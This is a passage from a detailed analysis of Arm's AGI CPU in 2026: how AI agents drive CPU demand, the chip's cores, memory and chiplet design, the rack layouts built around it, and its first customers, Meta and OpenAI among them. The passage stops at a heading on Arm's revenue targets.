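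Memory was a tighter limit than cores. An agent could briefly need 2 to 4 gigabytes, so the test machine's 128 gigabytes could hold 32 to 64 agents if each agent's peak amount were reserved. That many agents would use less than 36% of the CPU's capacity. Chang and colleagues saw one container reach 28 gigabytes, while the median peak was 0.8 gigabytes. The memory limit could still help sell CPUs, because server memory normally connects to a CPU, and an operator that runs out of memory may have to buy another server with cores it doesn't need.

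A single coding agent also gains little from extra cores. Adiletta and colleagues replayed recorded coding tasks on an Intel desktop processor, with simulated delays in place of the model. Going from one core to four made the median task at most 5% faster, and going to eight helped little more. Raising the clock speed from 2.5 to 5.5 gigahertz helped more, by 15% for one agent and 34% for eight agents at once. But Adiletta and colleagues also cite an experiment with a question-answering agent in which going from two cores to eight cut the delay 13-fold.

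The case for many cores therefore depends on running a very large number of agents together, and that number is growing fast. Awad cited data showing that agents' token use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, rose about 14-fold between February and October 2026. But accelerators produce the tokens, so the increase is evidence for more AI data centers of any kind and little evidence about the share of CPUs in them.

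### How better software could reduce the need

Much of the CPU capacity that agents occupy in 2026 does no useful work, and software can recover some of it. In the bug-fixing runs, start-up took more time than running the tools, mostly because the container system had to prepare large files for each new container. Operators could avoid part of this delay by keeping containers ready.

Chang and colleagues found that real sessions often hold memory while sitting idle for minutes or hours. Moving idle sessions' data elsewhere reduced memory use 4.6-fold in their test. They also found that agents repeat one another's work. In one search application, 27% of the distinct queries came up more than once and made up 67% of all searches. Storing the results removed 35% of the redundant searches. These methods were fairly simple, so further savings are probably possible.

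Operators can also share cores. Adiletta and colleagues describe a study in which CPUs and GPUs both had low average use but ran close to their limits in short bursts. The study's researchers built Agora, a system that pools CPUs between tasks so that one agent can use cores another has left idle. A data center that does this needs enough cores for the combined peak of all its agents, which is much lower than the sum of their separate peaks.

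These savings could make part of the rise in CPU demand temporary. Operators that bought cores quickly in 2026 to remove a bottleneck may later be able to run many more agents on them. But cheaper agents might attract more use, and total demand could keep growing. That would help CPU makers, but it wouldn't require four times as many cores per gigawatt.

### What AMD and Nvidia reported

Arm's competitors reported strong demand too. AMD, which sells EPYC server CPUs, said that its server sales to both cloud companies and other businesses more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a forecast of more than 80% growth. Chief executive Lisa Su called agents "the next killer app for CPUs in the cloud" (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). She also said that several of the largest model developers had chosen AMD's CPUs for head nodes. EconoTimes'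 *AMD expects revenue growth above 80% in 2027 on AI chip demand* (2026) reported that the company expected its server processor business to roughly double again in 2027.

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI accelerators, moved into the same market. Haas told investors that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said a week before Arm's launch that the company's Vera CPU would become a multi-billion-dollar business. Haas said that six months earlier, Huang had not thought Nvidia had a CPU business. Haas wanted to show that there was room for several sellers, so he may have somewhat simplified Huang's plans to suit that argument.

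Forecasts for the whole market differ by more than their dates can explain.

| Forecast | Made in | Market size |
|---|---|---|
| Futurum | March 2026 | $76.6 billion in 2029 |
| Arm | March 2026 | well over $100 billion in FYE31 |
| AMD | May 2026 | over $120 billion in 2030 |
| AMD | August 2026 | about $220 billion in 2030 |

AMD's two figures come from *AMD says server CPU market to hit US$220B by 2030* (Wang, 2026). Futurum expected growth to reach 34.9%, and another year at that rate would bring its forecast to about $103 billion in 2030, close to Arm's. AMD's August figure is roughly twice as high. AMD repeated it on 2 December and attributed the demand to agents' containers, head nodes and the underlying infrastructure, according to Eastmoney's *AMD预计2030年服务器CPU市场规模达2200亿美元 Agentic AI推动需求增长* (2026). Arm gives nearly the same three uses.

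AMD's sales are stronger evidence than its forecasts, because customers have paid for the chips. The sales show that the rise in CPU demand is real and reaches well beyond Arm. They don't show how much of it comes from agents, since sales could also have grown because AMD took customers from Intel, raised prices or sold replacements for old servers. The forecasts are much less certain. AMD raised its estimate for 2030 by about $100 billion in three months, and it could later have to lower it.

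## March to August 2026: how the chip is built

Arm gave the AGI CPU's main specifications at the March launch and described the design in much more detail in August at Hot Chips, an annual conference for processor engineers. Arm designed the chip for the kind of data center Haas described, where a great many programs run at once and power is limited, so it chose many cores running at moderate clock speeds, each with a lot of memory bandwidth.

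### The core and its caches

All the chip's cores are Neoverse V3. Microsoft's Cobalt 200 has 132 Neoverse V3 cores, according to ServeTheHome's *Arm AGI CPU Launched Establishing Arm as a Silicon Provider*.

A core works through a program's instructions in steps set by a clock. The V3 can decode up to ten instructions per cycle and complete up to eight, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). It can run them out of order, searching a window of at least 384 instructions for ones whose data has arrived, so one delayed instruction doesn't hold up everything behind it. This speeds up work that a program can't divide among cores. Adiletta and colleagues found that a coding agent gained more from a faster clock than from extra cores, so the speed of a single core probably matters a good deal for agents.

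Each core also has two vector units, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. They support the low-precision number formats common in AI, so a core can prepare data or run a small model, though an accelerator has far more hardware of this kind.

Arm's product brief gives a clock speed of 3.2 GHz with all cores busy and a maximum of 3.7 GHz. Arm often quotes the 3.7 GHz next to the 136 cores, but only the 64-core version reaches it, and the 136-core version stops at 3.5 GHz. In the keynote, Awad criticised x86 processors for speed boosts they cannot sustain. The 136-core AGI CPU has such a boost too, but it is only 9% above the all-core speed.

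Memory is much slower than the cores. Arm says data from memory arrives in under 100 nanoseconds, but at 3.2 GHz that can still be about 320 clock cycles, enough time for a core to complete some 2,500 instructions. The chip therefore keeps copies of recently used data in caches close to the cores. Each core has its own 2 MB cache, called the L2 cache, so programs on other cores can't push out data it is about to use. All the cores also share a 128 MB cache. The private caches of 136 cores total 272 MB, which Tom's Hardware mistakenly gives as the maximum size of the shared cache.

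### Two chiplets and the link between them

A foundry can't print a piece of silicon much larger than 800 square millimetres, according to The Next Platform. Arm split the processor into two identical chiplets, each with more than 50 billion transistors. TSMC makes them on N3P, a version of its 3nm process that was already well proven.

According to ServeTheHome's *Arm's AGI Data Center CPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), each chiplet has 70 cores in 35 tiles of two, half of the processor's memory controllers, and half of its connections to other devices. A mesh, which is a grid of wires and junctions, carries data between them. The mesh also has to keep the caches consistent, because when one core changes a value, other caches may still hold the old one. A directory called a snoop filter records which caches have a copy, so the mesh doesn't have to check every cache.

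The chiplets exchange data over a link that follows UCIe, an industry standard for joining chiplets. The link carries about 1 terabyte per second in each direction. Tom's Hardware reports that it has 16 modules of 16 lanes each, which at 32 gigabits per second per lane gives 1,024 gigabytes per second, consistent with that total. ServeTheHome reports only two modules of 16 lanes, which would carry 128 gigabytes per second at the same lane speed.

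In their latest server processors, AMD, Intel and Nvidia put the cores on some chiplets and the connections to the outside on others, which helps them fit more computing power into a package. A core's request for data may then have to cross to another chiplet to reach memory. In the AGI CPU, a request can reach half of the memory without leaving the core's chiplet, which Tom's Hardware considers fundamental to the chip's short memory delay.

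The 100-nanosecond figure may not cover the other half. The Next Platform understood from Awad that any core could reach any of the processor's memory in that time. After Hot Chips, Notebookcheck applied the figure only to local memory, and ServerNews' *До 136 ядер, 96 линий PCIe 6.0 и 12 каналов DDR5-8800* (2026) reported that a request to the other chiplet takes longer, without saying by how much. The figure more likely covers only local memory, since the extra trip to the other chiplet must take some time.

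This should matter little for agents. An operating system can treat the two halves of the memory as separate pools and keep each program's data next to the core that runs it. That works well for thousands of small containers, but less well for a large database spread over all the cores, because about half of its requests would go to the other chiplet. Even then, the traffic would peak at roughly 211 gigabytes per second in each direction, a fifth of what the link can carry, so the requests would take longer but would not have to queue.

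### From 140 cores to 136

The chip's core count of 136 puzzled observers in March. Arm had specified the V3 subsystem with 64 cores per chiplet, or 128 in all, and The Next Platform could count only 60 ordinary cores per chiplet in Arm's picture of the silicon. The publication guessed that the processor might have 144 cores, of which 136 worked.

The guess was close. The two chiplets have 70 cores each, for a total of 140, and Arm sells the processor with at least four switched off. Manufacturing leaves small random defects in the silicon, and without spares, one bad core would make a chiplet unusable for the largest version. ServeTheHome also gives the total as 144, but that contradicts its own count of 35 two-core tiles per chiplet. Design & Reuse's *Arm Reveals AGI Server CPU Architecture at Hot Chips* seems to place four spares on each chiplet, which would leave only 132 cores.

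Arm offers three versions. The table combines figures from Arm's product brief with clock speeds that ServeTheHome reported. The power figures and the first row of bandwidth figures come from division.

| | 136 cores | 128 cores | 64 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm's label | Max core count | TCO optimized | Max mem/core |
| Normal clock speed | 3.2 GHz | 3.2 GHz | 3.5 GHz |
| Maximum clock speed | 3.5 GHz | 3.5 GHz | 3.7 GHz |
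| Private L2 caches in total | 272 MB | 256 MB | 128 MB |
| Power per core at 300 W | 2.2 W | 2.3 W | 4.7 W |
| Peak memory bandwidth per core, calculated | 6.2 GB/s | 6.6 GB/s | 13.2 GB/s |
| The same, as Arm states it | 6 GB/s | 6.3 GB/s | 13 GB/s |

TCO stands for total cost of ownership, the cost of buying and running a machine over its life. The 128-core version can use processors with up to 12 faulty cores, so Arm can probably sell it for less. The 64-core version could use processors with even more faulty cores, but it also gives each core about twice as much power and memory bandwidth, which suits databases and other programs that read a lot of data.

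### Memory for 136 cores

The processor has 12 memory channels, six on each chiplet. The fastest memory it supports, DDR5-8800, makes 8.8 billion transfers per second on each channel. Each transfer moves 8 bytes, so one channel carries 70.4 gigabytes per second and all 12 carry 844.8, or about 6.2 for each of the 136 cores.

Arm's own figures are slightly lower. All three would be correct for DDR5-8400, a slower grade of memory, which gives 5.9, 6.3 and 12.6 gigabytes per second per core. Arm may have calculated them for that grade or just left a margin.

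The memory a buyer installs makes a bigger difference. Tom's Hardware noted in August that DDR5-8800 server modules were not yet on the market. Agrawal writes in *Introducing the Arm AGI CPU 1OU Dual Node Reference Server* that the server Arm designed as a model for manufacturers uses DDR5-8000. Installing two modules per channel adds capacity, but ServeTheHome reports that it slows the memory to DDR5-6400.

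| Memory | Peak for the processor | Per core, with 136 cores |
|---|---|---|
| DDR5-8800, one module per channel | 845 GB/s | 6.2 GB/s |
| DDR5-8000, as in Arm's server | 768 GB/s | 5.6 GB/s |
| DDR5-6400, two modules per channel | 614 GB/s | 4.5 GB/s |

These are theoretical peaks, and real programs get less. Awad said in Arm's launch-day media session that agents need about four to six gigabytes per second per core, and even the slowest option's peak is within that range.

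Memory capacity could be a bigger problem than speed. Arm's reference server has 768 gigabytes for each processor. Zheng and colleagues measured a peak of 2 to 4 gigabytes per coding agent, so this is enough for 192 to 384 agents. At 13.2% of a core each, they would keep only 25 to 51 of the 136 cores busy. Supermicro (2026) lists up to 3 terabytes for one processor, which would fit four times as many agents, enough to occupy at least 101 cores and possibly all 136. Slower server cores would raise these core counts somewhat, but a buyer who wants to run coding agents on all 136 cores will probably need much more memory than Arm's reference server has.

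The memory controllers let an operator limit how much bandwidth each program takes, so that one demanding job doesn't slow down the rest on a machine that many users share. They also support Chipkill, an error-correction method that lets a server keep running when one of the chips on a memory module fails.

### Connections to accelerators and extra memory

The AGI CPU connects to accelerators, network cards and storage through 96 lanes of PCIe 6.0, the common standard for attaching devices inside a server. A lane carries about 8 gigabytes per second in each direction, so the total is about 768 gigabytes per second each way. This is close to the processor's memory bandwidth, and ServeTheHome reports that Arm meant the two to match. An accelerator normally takes 16 lanes, so one processor could connect to six if nothing else used the lanes.

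The speed is most useful in a head node, but it also helps when agents call tools, because the requests and results pass through the network card or storage. Arm originally specified the V3 subsystem with PCIe 5.0, which is half as fast.

The processor doesn't support NVLink, Nvidia's faster connection for its own chips, so Nvidia's GPUs have to connect to it over PCIe. Awad said Arm had announced NVLink for a future subsystem and was considering it for later AGI CPUs.

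The same lanes can carry CXL 3.0, a protocol that lets a processor use memory on an attached device almost as if it were its own. This could relieve the shortage of memory for agents. ServeTheHome wrote in March that CXL memory devices were becoming very popular because memory chips were hard to get. But memory attached this way is slower than ordinary memory, and it uses lanes that could otherwise connect accelerators.

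Arm's product brief lists support only for CXL Type 3, which covers memory devices. When a journalist asked about this at the launch, Awad said the chip also supported Types 1 and 2, which let accelerators keep cached copies of the CPU's data. Arm's product page still lists only Type 3, so a buyer who needs Type 1 or 2 may not be able to rely on his answer.

### One thread per core

Each core in the AGI CPU runs only one thread at a time. A thread is a sequence of instructions that the operating system can schedule separately. Many x86 server processors can run two threads on each core at once through simultaneous multithreading (SMT), so when one thread is waiting for data, the other can use the idle circuits.

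Awad's main reason was memory bandwidth. SMT doubles the number of threads but adds no memory channels. If the AGI CPU ran 272 threads, each would have about 3.1 gigabytes per second, less than the four to six he considered ideal. Two threads on a core also compete for its circuits and caches, so each runs more slowly than it would alone. In Arm's launch keynote, he said that data center operators often had to install at least 30% more capacity to make up for effects like these, but gave no source.

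SMT is also a security risk, as The Next Platform pointed out, because programs that share a core's circuits have more opportunities to spy on each other. An operator that runs agents for many customers may not know what code those agents will execute. The operator could turn SMT off on an x86 processor, but would then lose its benefit.

The case for SMT is that it gets more total work out of a core for much less silicon than a second core would need. Awad accepted that it makes sense for programs that use little bandwidth and spend a lot of time waiting. Agents spend a lot of time waiting too, but mostly for a model to answer, which takes several seconds. The operating system can give the core to another program during that time, with or without SMT. SMT helps with the much shorter waits for memory, and the tools an agent runs determine how often those occur.

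Awad presented Arm's estimates for an unnamed x86 processor with SMT off and on. Turning SMT on reduced the performance of each thread but slightly improved performance per watt. He said the improvement was too small to "change the calculus". But his estimates counted many of the extra threads as idle because the processor lacked the memory and I/O bandwidth he assumed they would need. SMT would do better with programs that need less bandwidth.

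Like the AGI CPU, Intel's x86 Sierra Forest and Clearwater Forest chips lack SMT. The Next Platform calculated that a 144-core Sierra Forest uses 2.3 watts per core, almost the same as the AGI CPU's 2.2. Asked about these Intel chips, Awad said they had less memory bandwidth and slower cores.

### 300 or 420 watts

At the launch, Arm's slides gave the chip a thermal design power (TDP) of 300 watts. TDP is the amount of heat the cooling system must be able to remove. A journalist pointed out that the product brief listed up to 420 watts. Awad thought this might be a typo and said the chip "certainly doesn't go that high".

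The current version of the brief no longer mentions 420 watts. It gives a "base TDP" of 300 watts, which a footnote describes as a preset value within a range that customers can configure. The 300 watts are therefore the default setting, although Digital Citizen's *Arm AGI CPU Packs 136 Neoverse V3 Cores* calls them a maximum. The brief doesn't give the upper end of the range. It could be 350 watts, because Agrawal writes that Arm designed its reference server to cool a 350-watt chip with air at 40°C. The 420 watts might also have been a real upper limit that Arm later dropped or decided not to publish.

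### From a blade to a rack

Arm's reference server is a flat unit, or blade, that holds two computers, each with its own 136-core processor, memory, storage and network card. A blade has 272 cores, and a full rack of 30 blades has 8,160.

Agrawal gives 1,100 watts per blade, so the air-cooled rack's 30 blades need 33 of the 36 kilowatts it can supply. Raising all 60 processors from 300 to 350 watts would use the remaining 3 kilowatts. At 420 watts per processor, the rack would need about 40 kilowatts, which exceeds its limit.

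The memory figure for this rack is less certain. Awad (2026), in *Mohamed Awad Arm Everywhere Presentation*, lists more than 180 terabytes, which is 3 terabytes per processor. The blade that Agrawal describes has only a quarter as much per processor, so 30 of them would hold about 46 terabytes. Larger memory modules usually draw more power, so a rack with 180 terabytes might not stay within 36 kilowatts.

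For denser installations, Supermicro builds a liquid-cooled server with four computers, each with two processors. A wide rack holds 42 of these servers, for a total of 336 processors and 45,696 cores. That is 5.6 times as many cores as in the air-cooled rack, but the power rating, 200 kilowatts, is also 5.6 times as high, so both racks have about 227 cores per kilowatt. The liquid-cooled rack's main advantage is that it saves floor space.

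Buyers can also choose less extreme layouts. The table shows Arm's rack and four from Supermicro, all with 136-core processors.

| Rack | Cooling | Processors | Cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Arm blades | Air | 60 | 8,160 |
| 24 standard servers | Air | 48 | 6,528 |
| 9 servers with up to 72 GPUs | Air | 18 | 2,448 |
| 16 four-computer servers | Liquid | 128 | 17,408 |
| 42 four-computer servers | Liquid | 336 | 45,696 |

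Supermicro's brief gives 26,112 cores for the rack with 128 processors, but that many cores would take 192 processors. Arm (2026) also described the rack as holding 128 processors when Supermicro showed it in October.

The GPU rack has 34 CPU cores for each GPU, far fewer than the 200 to 240 per accelerator that Haas's forecast implies. To reach 200 cores per GPU, an operator would have to add about one and a half of Arm's air-cooled racks for every full GPU rack.

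At the launch, Arm compared its air-cooled rack with a 36-kilowatt x86 rack of 17 servers and 4,352 cores. This works out at 256 cores per server, or two 128-core processors. If the x86 rack used the 500-watt processors Agrawal mentions, its processors would draw 17 kilowatts, compared with 18 for Arm's. Arm's rack has 1.9 times as many cores for nearly the same processor power. Its claim of more than twice the performance would therefore hold if each Arm core were only slightly faster than an x86 core.

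With SMT on, the x86 rack can run 8,704 threads, more than the 8,160 on Arm's rack. Arm's density advantage therefore depends on Awad's argument that two threads on one core are worth much less than two cores.

### The name

AGI normally stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI system that can match people at most intellectual work. At the launch, a journalist asked Haas how much to read into the name and what it implied about when AGI would arrive. Haas replied that CPUs would be everywhere, that AI would be part of what they did, and that a name combining the two "just felt right". He didn't say what the letters stood for or when he thought AGI would arrive.

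In Arm's promotional film, a speaker said that Arm had built the chip for agentic AI "and specifically for AGI in the future". Tom's Hardware's *Arm moves beyond IP with AGI CPU silicon* used Arm's phrase "agentic AI infrastructure" for the work of coordinating accelerators and moving data. Some readers thought AGI stood for this phrase, although the initials don't match. Others complained that the name could lead investors to think Arm had achieved artificial general intelligence.

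Despite its name, the AGI CPU is a general-purpose processor. It runs Linux and the same software as other Arm server chips, and it would be suitable for a website or a database.

### The next two chips

Arm has committed to two successors, the AGI CPU 2 and 3. Haas said in March that both were coming soon, but Awad's presentation listed the AGI CPU 2 for 2027 and the AGI CPU 3 under "future". The 2027 date is for samples, the early chips that customers use for testing. Customers already had samples of the first AGI CPU in March 2026, and Arm planned to start production by the end of the year. If the next chip takes as long to go from samples to production, production would begin between late 2027 and autumn 2028.

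Awad declined to say how Arm would manufacture or package the AGI CPU 2. His presentation showed two new subsystems, V4 and V5, alongside the future chips. Those chips will probably use them, as the first chip uses V3, but Arm would also license V4 and V5 to other companies.

In September 2026, Arm announced another subsystem, the Neoverse CSS N4, for customers who want to build their own chips. *Arm expands AI chip push with Neoverse CSS N4 and AGI CPU* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that it supports up to 128 cores on a single piece of silicon and PCIe 7.0, the next version of the standard. Arm presents it as the successor to an earlier subsystem, the N3.

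## Meta, OpenAI and the other first customers

At the launch, Arm named nine customers for the AGI CPU: Meta, OpenAI, Cerebras, Cloudflare, F5, Positron, Rebellions, SAP and SK Telecom. Most gave some idea of why they wanted the chip, but none of their launch statements included a quantity, price or delivery date.

### Meta's part in the chip

Arm calls Meta its lead partner and co-developer. The two companies don't explain in their announcements how they divided the work, but Meta seems to have contributed mostly at the beginning and end of the project. It set targets for performance and power, agreed on a low-risk design with Arm, adapted its software and designed boards and racks for the finished processor. Arm probably designed the silicon, since Meta had said it was in no position to build a CPU. The companies also didn't disclose whether Meta paid any of the development costs.

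Meta has no exclusive right to the chip. In Arm's launch keynote, Janardhan said it was "not just a Meta CPU" and that he expected the whole industry to build on it. Meta (2026) promised to publish its board and rack designs through the Open Compute Project, an organisation where companies share data center hardware designs. In October, Arm presented Meta's rack design, Yosemite YV5, at the project's annual summit.

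Sharing the chip with other buyers makes sense for Meta because Arm can then spread its development costs over more processors, and server makers can produce the same parts in larger numbers. Janardhan also said that challenging "the incumbents" leads to innovation across the industry. A new competitor for Intel and AMD could lower the prices Meta pays even for chips it doesn't buy from Arm.

The partnership covers several generations of the chip, and Janardhan said later ones were already in preparation. Awad told investors that Meta and some other customers had committed to the first two generations and that customers were helping to define the third. Haas expected buyers to replace the chips after about five years, but Arm plans to release new ones more often. Meta would therefore probably use the second generation mainly in new data centers rather than to replace the first.

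Meta's new data centers will need a lot of CPUs. Janardhan said one cluster, Prometheus, would reach about a gigawatt by the end of 2026 and another, Hyperion, would grow to five gigawatts within a few years. Arm doesn't expect to start commercial deliveries until early 2027, so Prometheus must have started with mostly other CPUs.

Meta plans to use the chip for both AI and general-purpose computing. In AI servers, it will work alongside Meta's own accelerators, called MTIA (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator). When a journalist asked about the deal at Arm's launch-day media session, Haas mentioned Meta's use of the chip as a head node. Four months later, in Arm's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), he gave Meta as an example of a customer for agents and general-purpose servers.

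The chip can do all of these jobs, but the mix affects how many Meta will need. The number of head nodes depends on how many accelerators Meta installs. General-purpose computing could include much of the work behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, which more than three billion people use every day. Neither Arm nor Meta has said how Meta will divide its chips between head nodes and general-purpose computing.

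### Moving Meta's software from x86

According to Saab, the 90-day translation in 2022 took about a tenth of the time Meta needed to get Arm systems ready for production. Meta probably spent part of the remaining time waiting for suitable hardware.

The other part was tuning. A compiler can translate most code for Arm automatically. But programmers write some of the most heavily used parts by hand for a particular processor, often with vector instructions, and someone has to rewrite these for Arm. Saab said one engineer did this work at first. The engineer had never used NEON or SVE, Arm's two sets of vector instructions, but got some of Meta's most important programs running on Arm.

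Saab said typical programs now ran about as fast on Arm as on the alternatives and did much more work per watt. He gave no figures, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from the AGI CPU rather than the Arm systems Meta already had.

He also said AI had made the move much easier. Meta's engineers were using language models to speed up code they had already tuned for Arm by another 10 or 20%, and Saab no longer wrote any code by hand. He put the barrier for a company starting in 2026 at "close to zero". That may be true of translating the code, but a company must still test its programs on real servers and run them reliably for a long time before it can depend on them.

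Meta also had the advantage of owning most of its code. A company that buys its software has to wait for the supplier to port it to Arm. Haas acknowledged in Arm's investor session that old software still kept Arm out of large parts of the business market.

### Meta's other suppliers

Meta also buys CPUs from AMD and Nvidia, so it doesn't depend on Arm's chip. Its software already ran on AMD's x86 processors, and the programs it translated for Arm can also run on Nvidia's Vera. Awad told journalists that software tuned for one Neoverse chip "just works" on another. This compatibility helped Arm by letting Meta prepare its software before the chip was ready, but it also makes it easier for Meta to switch to another Arm-based processor.

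The first chip will be in only a small share of Meta's servers. Arm told investors to expect a price close to the roughly $2,000 that it said comparable x86 processors cost. At that price, the roughly $2 billion of demand that Arm reported in July would be about a million chips. Janardhan said Meta had tens of millions of servers, so even if Meta bought all of those chips and used one per server, they would be in no more than about 5% of its servers.

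Arm probably depends more on Meta than Meta does on Arm. Meta is the only hyperscaler among the nine customers, and Arm is counting on it for at least two generations. Charles Shi, an analyst at Needham, asked how Arm would keep such customers from eventually designing their own CPUs, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft have done. Haas replied that the market was large enough for both Arm's chips and the hyperscalers' own, and that hyperscalers might not be able to make one for every purpose. He didn't mention anything that would keep Meta from leaving. Meta already designs its own accelerators, so it could realistically design its own CPU in the long run.

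### OpenAI

Kevin Weil, who works on using AI for science at OpenAI, joined Haas on stage at the launch. He mentioned the containers and scripts that agents need, but talked mostly about power. He said that "I need more compute" was one of the most common things he heard at OpenAI. A CPU that did the same work with less power would leave more power for running models, which could work on hard problems for longer.

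Using Arm's processor in a head node saves a fairly small amount of power. Supermicro's rack of up to 72 GPUs has 18 of the processors. If each uses 300 watts, compared with 500 for a large x86 processor, the rack saves 3.6 kilowatts, or 50 watts per GPU. The Next Platform's estimate of 500,000 to 600,000 accelerators per gigawatt is about 1,700 to 2,000 watts per accelerator, including everything around it. OpenAI could therefore save about 3% of its power, enough for roughly 15,000 more accelerators in a gigawatt data center.

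Weil didn't mention an order, a quantity or a date. OpenAI's written statement, which Arm published alongside other partners' statements, is firmer. Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of industrial compute, wrote that the chip "will play an important role in our infrastructure as we scale". He expected it to strengthen the "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates large AI workloads. At the end of the keynote, Haas included OpenAI in a list of "committed customers".

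A CNBC journalist then asked Haas whether a deal with OpenAI was coming, and how much money, how many chips and how many years the Meta deal covered. Haas called OpenAI "an amazing partner" and put off financial questions until the investor session, where Arm presented revenue forecasts but gave no terms for either company. In July he added only that OpenAI, like Cerebras, would use the chip largely in head nodes.

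OpenAI also had reasons beyond the chip itself to support the launch. SoftBank, Arm's majority owner, is OpenAI's partner in Stargate. OpenAI is unlikely to pair a poor CPU with very expensive accelerators just to please a partner, but its endorsement is less independent than one from a company without such ties.

### Seven smaller customers

The table shows how the other seven customers plan to use the chip, based on Arm's announcements and the customers' own published statements.

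| Customer | Business | Planned use | What its statement commits it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | AI accelerators | Head nodes | Welcomes the chip, mentions no purchase |
| Positron | AI accelerators | Head nodes | Sees an "opportunity" to combine the chip with its own |
| Rebellions | AI accelerators | Head nodes | New servers that contain the chip |
| SK Telecom | Telecoms and AI data centers | AI servers with Rebellions accelerators | Data centers that include the chip |
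| Cloudflare | Network that speeds up and protects websites | Network traffic, agents and general-purpose servers | Praises the chip, mentions no purchase |
| F5 | Systems that distribute and protect network traffic | Network traffic | No statement among the launch partners |
| SAP | Business software | Its database and business applications | Sees an "opportunity", mentions no purchase |

Only Rebellions and SK Telecom described a specific system that would use the chip. The other companies may have made firm promises to Arm in private, but the public evidence for their orders comes almost entirely from Arm.

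Rebellions, a South Korean company, is the clearest example of a head node. Its RebelServer combines the AGI CPU with the company's Rebel100 accelerators. When someone sends a question to an AI model on a server of this kind, the work typically goes like this:

1. The question arrives through the network card, and the CPU turns its text into tokens.
2. The CPU groups the question with others and sends the data to the accelerators.
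3. The accelerators read the question and generate the answer, token by token.
4. The CPU turns the tokens back into text and sends the answer. If the model has asked for a tool instead, the CPU can run it and pass the result to the accelerators, which then continue.

FuriosaAI, another accelerator company, demonstrated much the same division of work in October. In its system, the CPU's memory also adds room for long conversations and other large data. This could help these companies because an accelerator's built-in memory is limited.

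A small accelerator company can save a lot of money by buying a finished CPU and keeping its engineers on the accelerator, but it will only need as many of Arm's chips as its own sales require. The largest accelerator makers are harder for Arm to win as customers. In July, Vivek Arya of Bank of America pointed out that Nvidia, Amazon and Google all had their own Arm-based CPUs, often designed together with their accelerators. Haas answered that Google's use of its Axion CPU with its accelerators showed there was a place for Arm in such systems. Axion does show a place for Arm's designs, but Arm earns only a royalty on each one, and Google doesn't need an AGI CPU in the same server.

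Arm's customer list may also count some demand twice. SK Telecom plans to put the AGI CPU and Rebellions' accelerators in its data centers and run its own AI model, A.X, on them. If it buys complete servers from Rebellions, some of the same chips would count as demand from both companies.

Haas said that Cloudflare and F5 could use the chip in the data plane, the part of a network that handles the traffic itself. Agents create more of this work because each call to a website or outside tool has to pass through systems that direct it and check it for attacks. However, Cloudflare's statement refers only to the need for efficient computing across a global network, which the company would have even without agents.

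SAP wants the chip for its HANA database. Haas said SAP will build its own system around the chip and may send work that doesn't fit there to Amazon's cloud. Awad said more than 10,000 companies used Arm chips in the cloud and many were looking for something similar for their own buildings. SAP could help Arm reach these companies, but most are probably too small for Arm to supply directly, since it is concentrating on the largest buyers.

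### The companies that only voiced support

Arm also announced that more than 50 companies supported its move into chips. Its list of 53 includes the nine customers and three of the server makers. Arm did not present any of the other 41 as buyers.

Many of the 41 earn money from the chip or hope to. TSMC manufactures it, and Amkor helped develop its packaging and testing. Others, such as GitHub and MongoDB, provide software that runs on Arm processors.

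Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are on the list too, but all four have their own Arm-based CPUs, and none said it would buy Arm's chip. Amazon wrote about Graviton in its statement, and neither Amazon nor Nvidia mentioned the AGI CPU. Google and Microsoft praised the new chip but also promoted their own.

A few supporters may have moved closer to buying. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing was already evaluating the chip in March. FuriosaAI was only a supporter then, and its October demonstration suggests serious interest, though a demonstration needs very few chips. Oracle's position is the least clear. In March, it called the chip "an important milestone" but didn't mention a purchase. In July, Haas mentioned Oracle's cloud business while listing customers and their uses, but he didn't say Oracle had ordered any.

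### How firm the orders are

Haas told investors that Arm would have a backlog of undelivered orders from every customer whose logo it had shown that day. He stressed that these companies weren't merely evaluating the chip. Awad had said in the keynote that customers were evaluating it "as we speak". Both statements can be true, because large buyers often test early samples after agreeing to a purchase. But Haas said that Arm would have the orders, so some customers had probably not placed theirs yet.

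David Gibson of MST Financial asked whether the commitments included minimum quantities and whether the volumes and prices were fixed. Haas replied that Child would not have let him show any numbers that Child wasn't confident in. He called the forecast very conservative but didn't answer either part of the question. Without minimum quantities, a customer could keep its commitment and still buy far fewer chips than Arm expects. Arm did say that prices would vary with the customer and the volume.

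Mark Lipacis of Evercore ISI asked whether a handful of companies would account for most sales. Haas expected a "very diverse customer base" but did not break down sales by customer. Meta and OpenAI operate on a far larger scale than most of the other seven customers, so early sales could easily depend on one or two companies.

The commitments had become firmer by November. 羅's *〈財報〉Arm營收年增27%仍難振信心 權利金收入失色、盤後一度跌3.5%* (2026) reports that Arm had purchase orders from several customers extending into calendar 2027. 凤凰網's *Arm第二财季营收14.43亿美元增27%，GAAP净利润降45%* (2026) also reports these orders and places the first commercial deliveries in the fourth quarter of FYE27 (January to March 2027).

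Purchase orders are much better evidence than a customer's logo on a slide, because they normally state a quantity and a price. But neither report names the customers or specifies whether they can cancel or postpone their orders. The orders must be mostly for the first chip, because Arm plans only samples of the second for 2027, so commitments to the second chip are probably less binding.

### Customers in China and US export rules

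Arm had no Chinese customers to announce in March. Haas said the chip would suit companies in China for the same reasons as anywhere else. In July, he reported that Arm had added "multiple customers in the US and China", but didn't name them or say how many were in each country.

US export rules restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China. When an analyst asked about them in March, Haas said that, as far as Arm understood the rules, nothing about the AGI CPU would trigger them, and that Arm would comply if they changed. His reading is plausible, because the main limits on AI chips depend on how much arithmetic a chip can do, and a CPU does far less than a large accelerator. But this was Arm's own interpretation, and Haas didn't mention a licence or a ruling from the US government.

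Even if Chinese companies can buy the CPU freely, the rules would still require permission for a server that combines it with a restricted accelerator. Chinese customers are therefore more likely to use the chip in CPU-only racks, or as a head node for accelerators made in China.

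## March 2026: the revenue targets and the rise in Arm's stock

Arm expects the AGI CPU to bring in about $15 billion in FYE31, the year to March 2031. That is three times Arm's total revenue in FYE26. Child presented the target to investors on the day of the launch, along with forecasts of $10 billion from licences and royalties and earnings of more than $9 a share.

### The targets for FYE31

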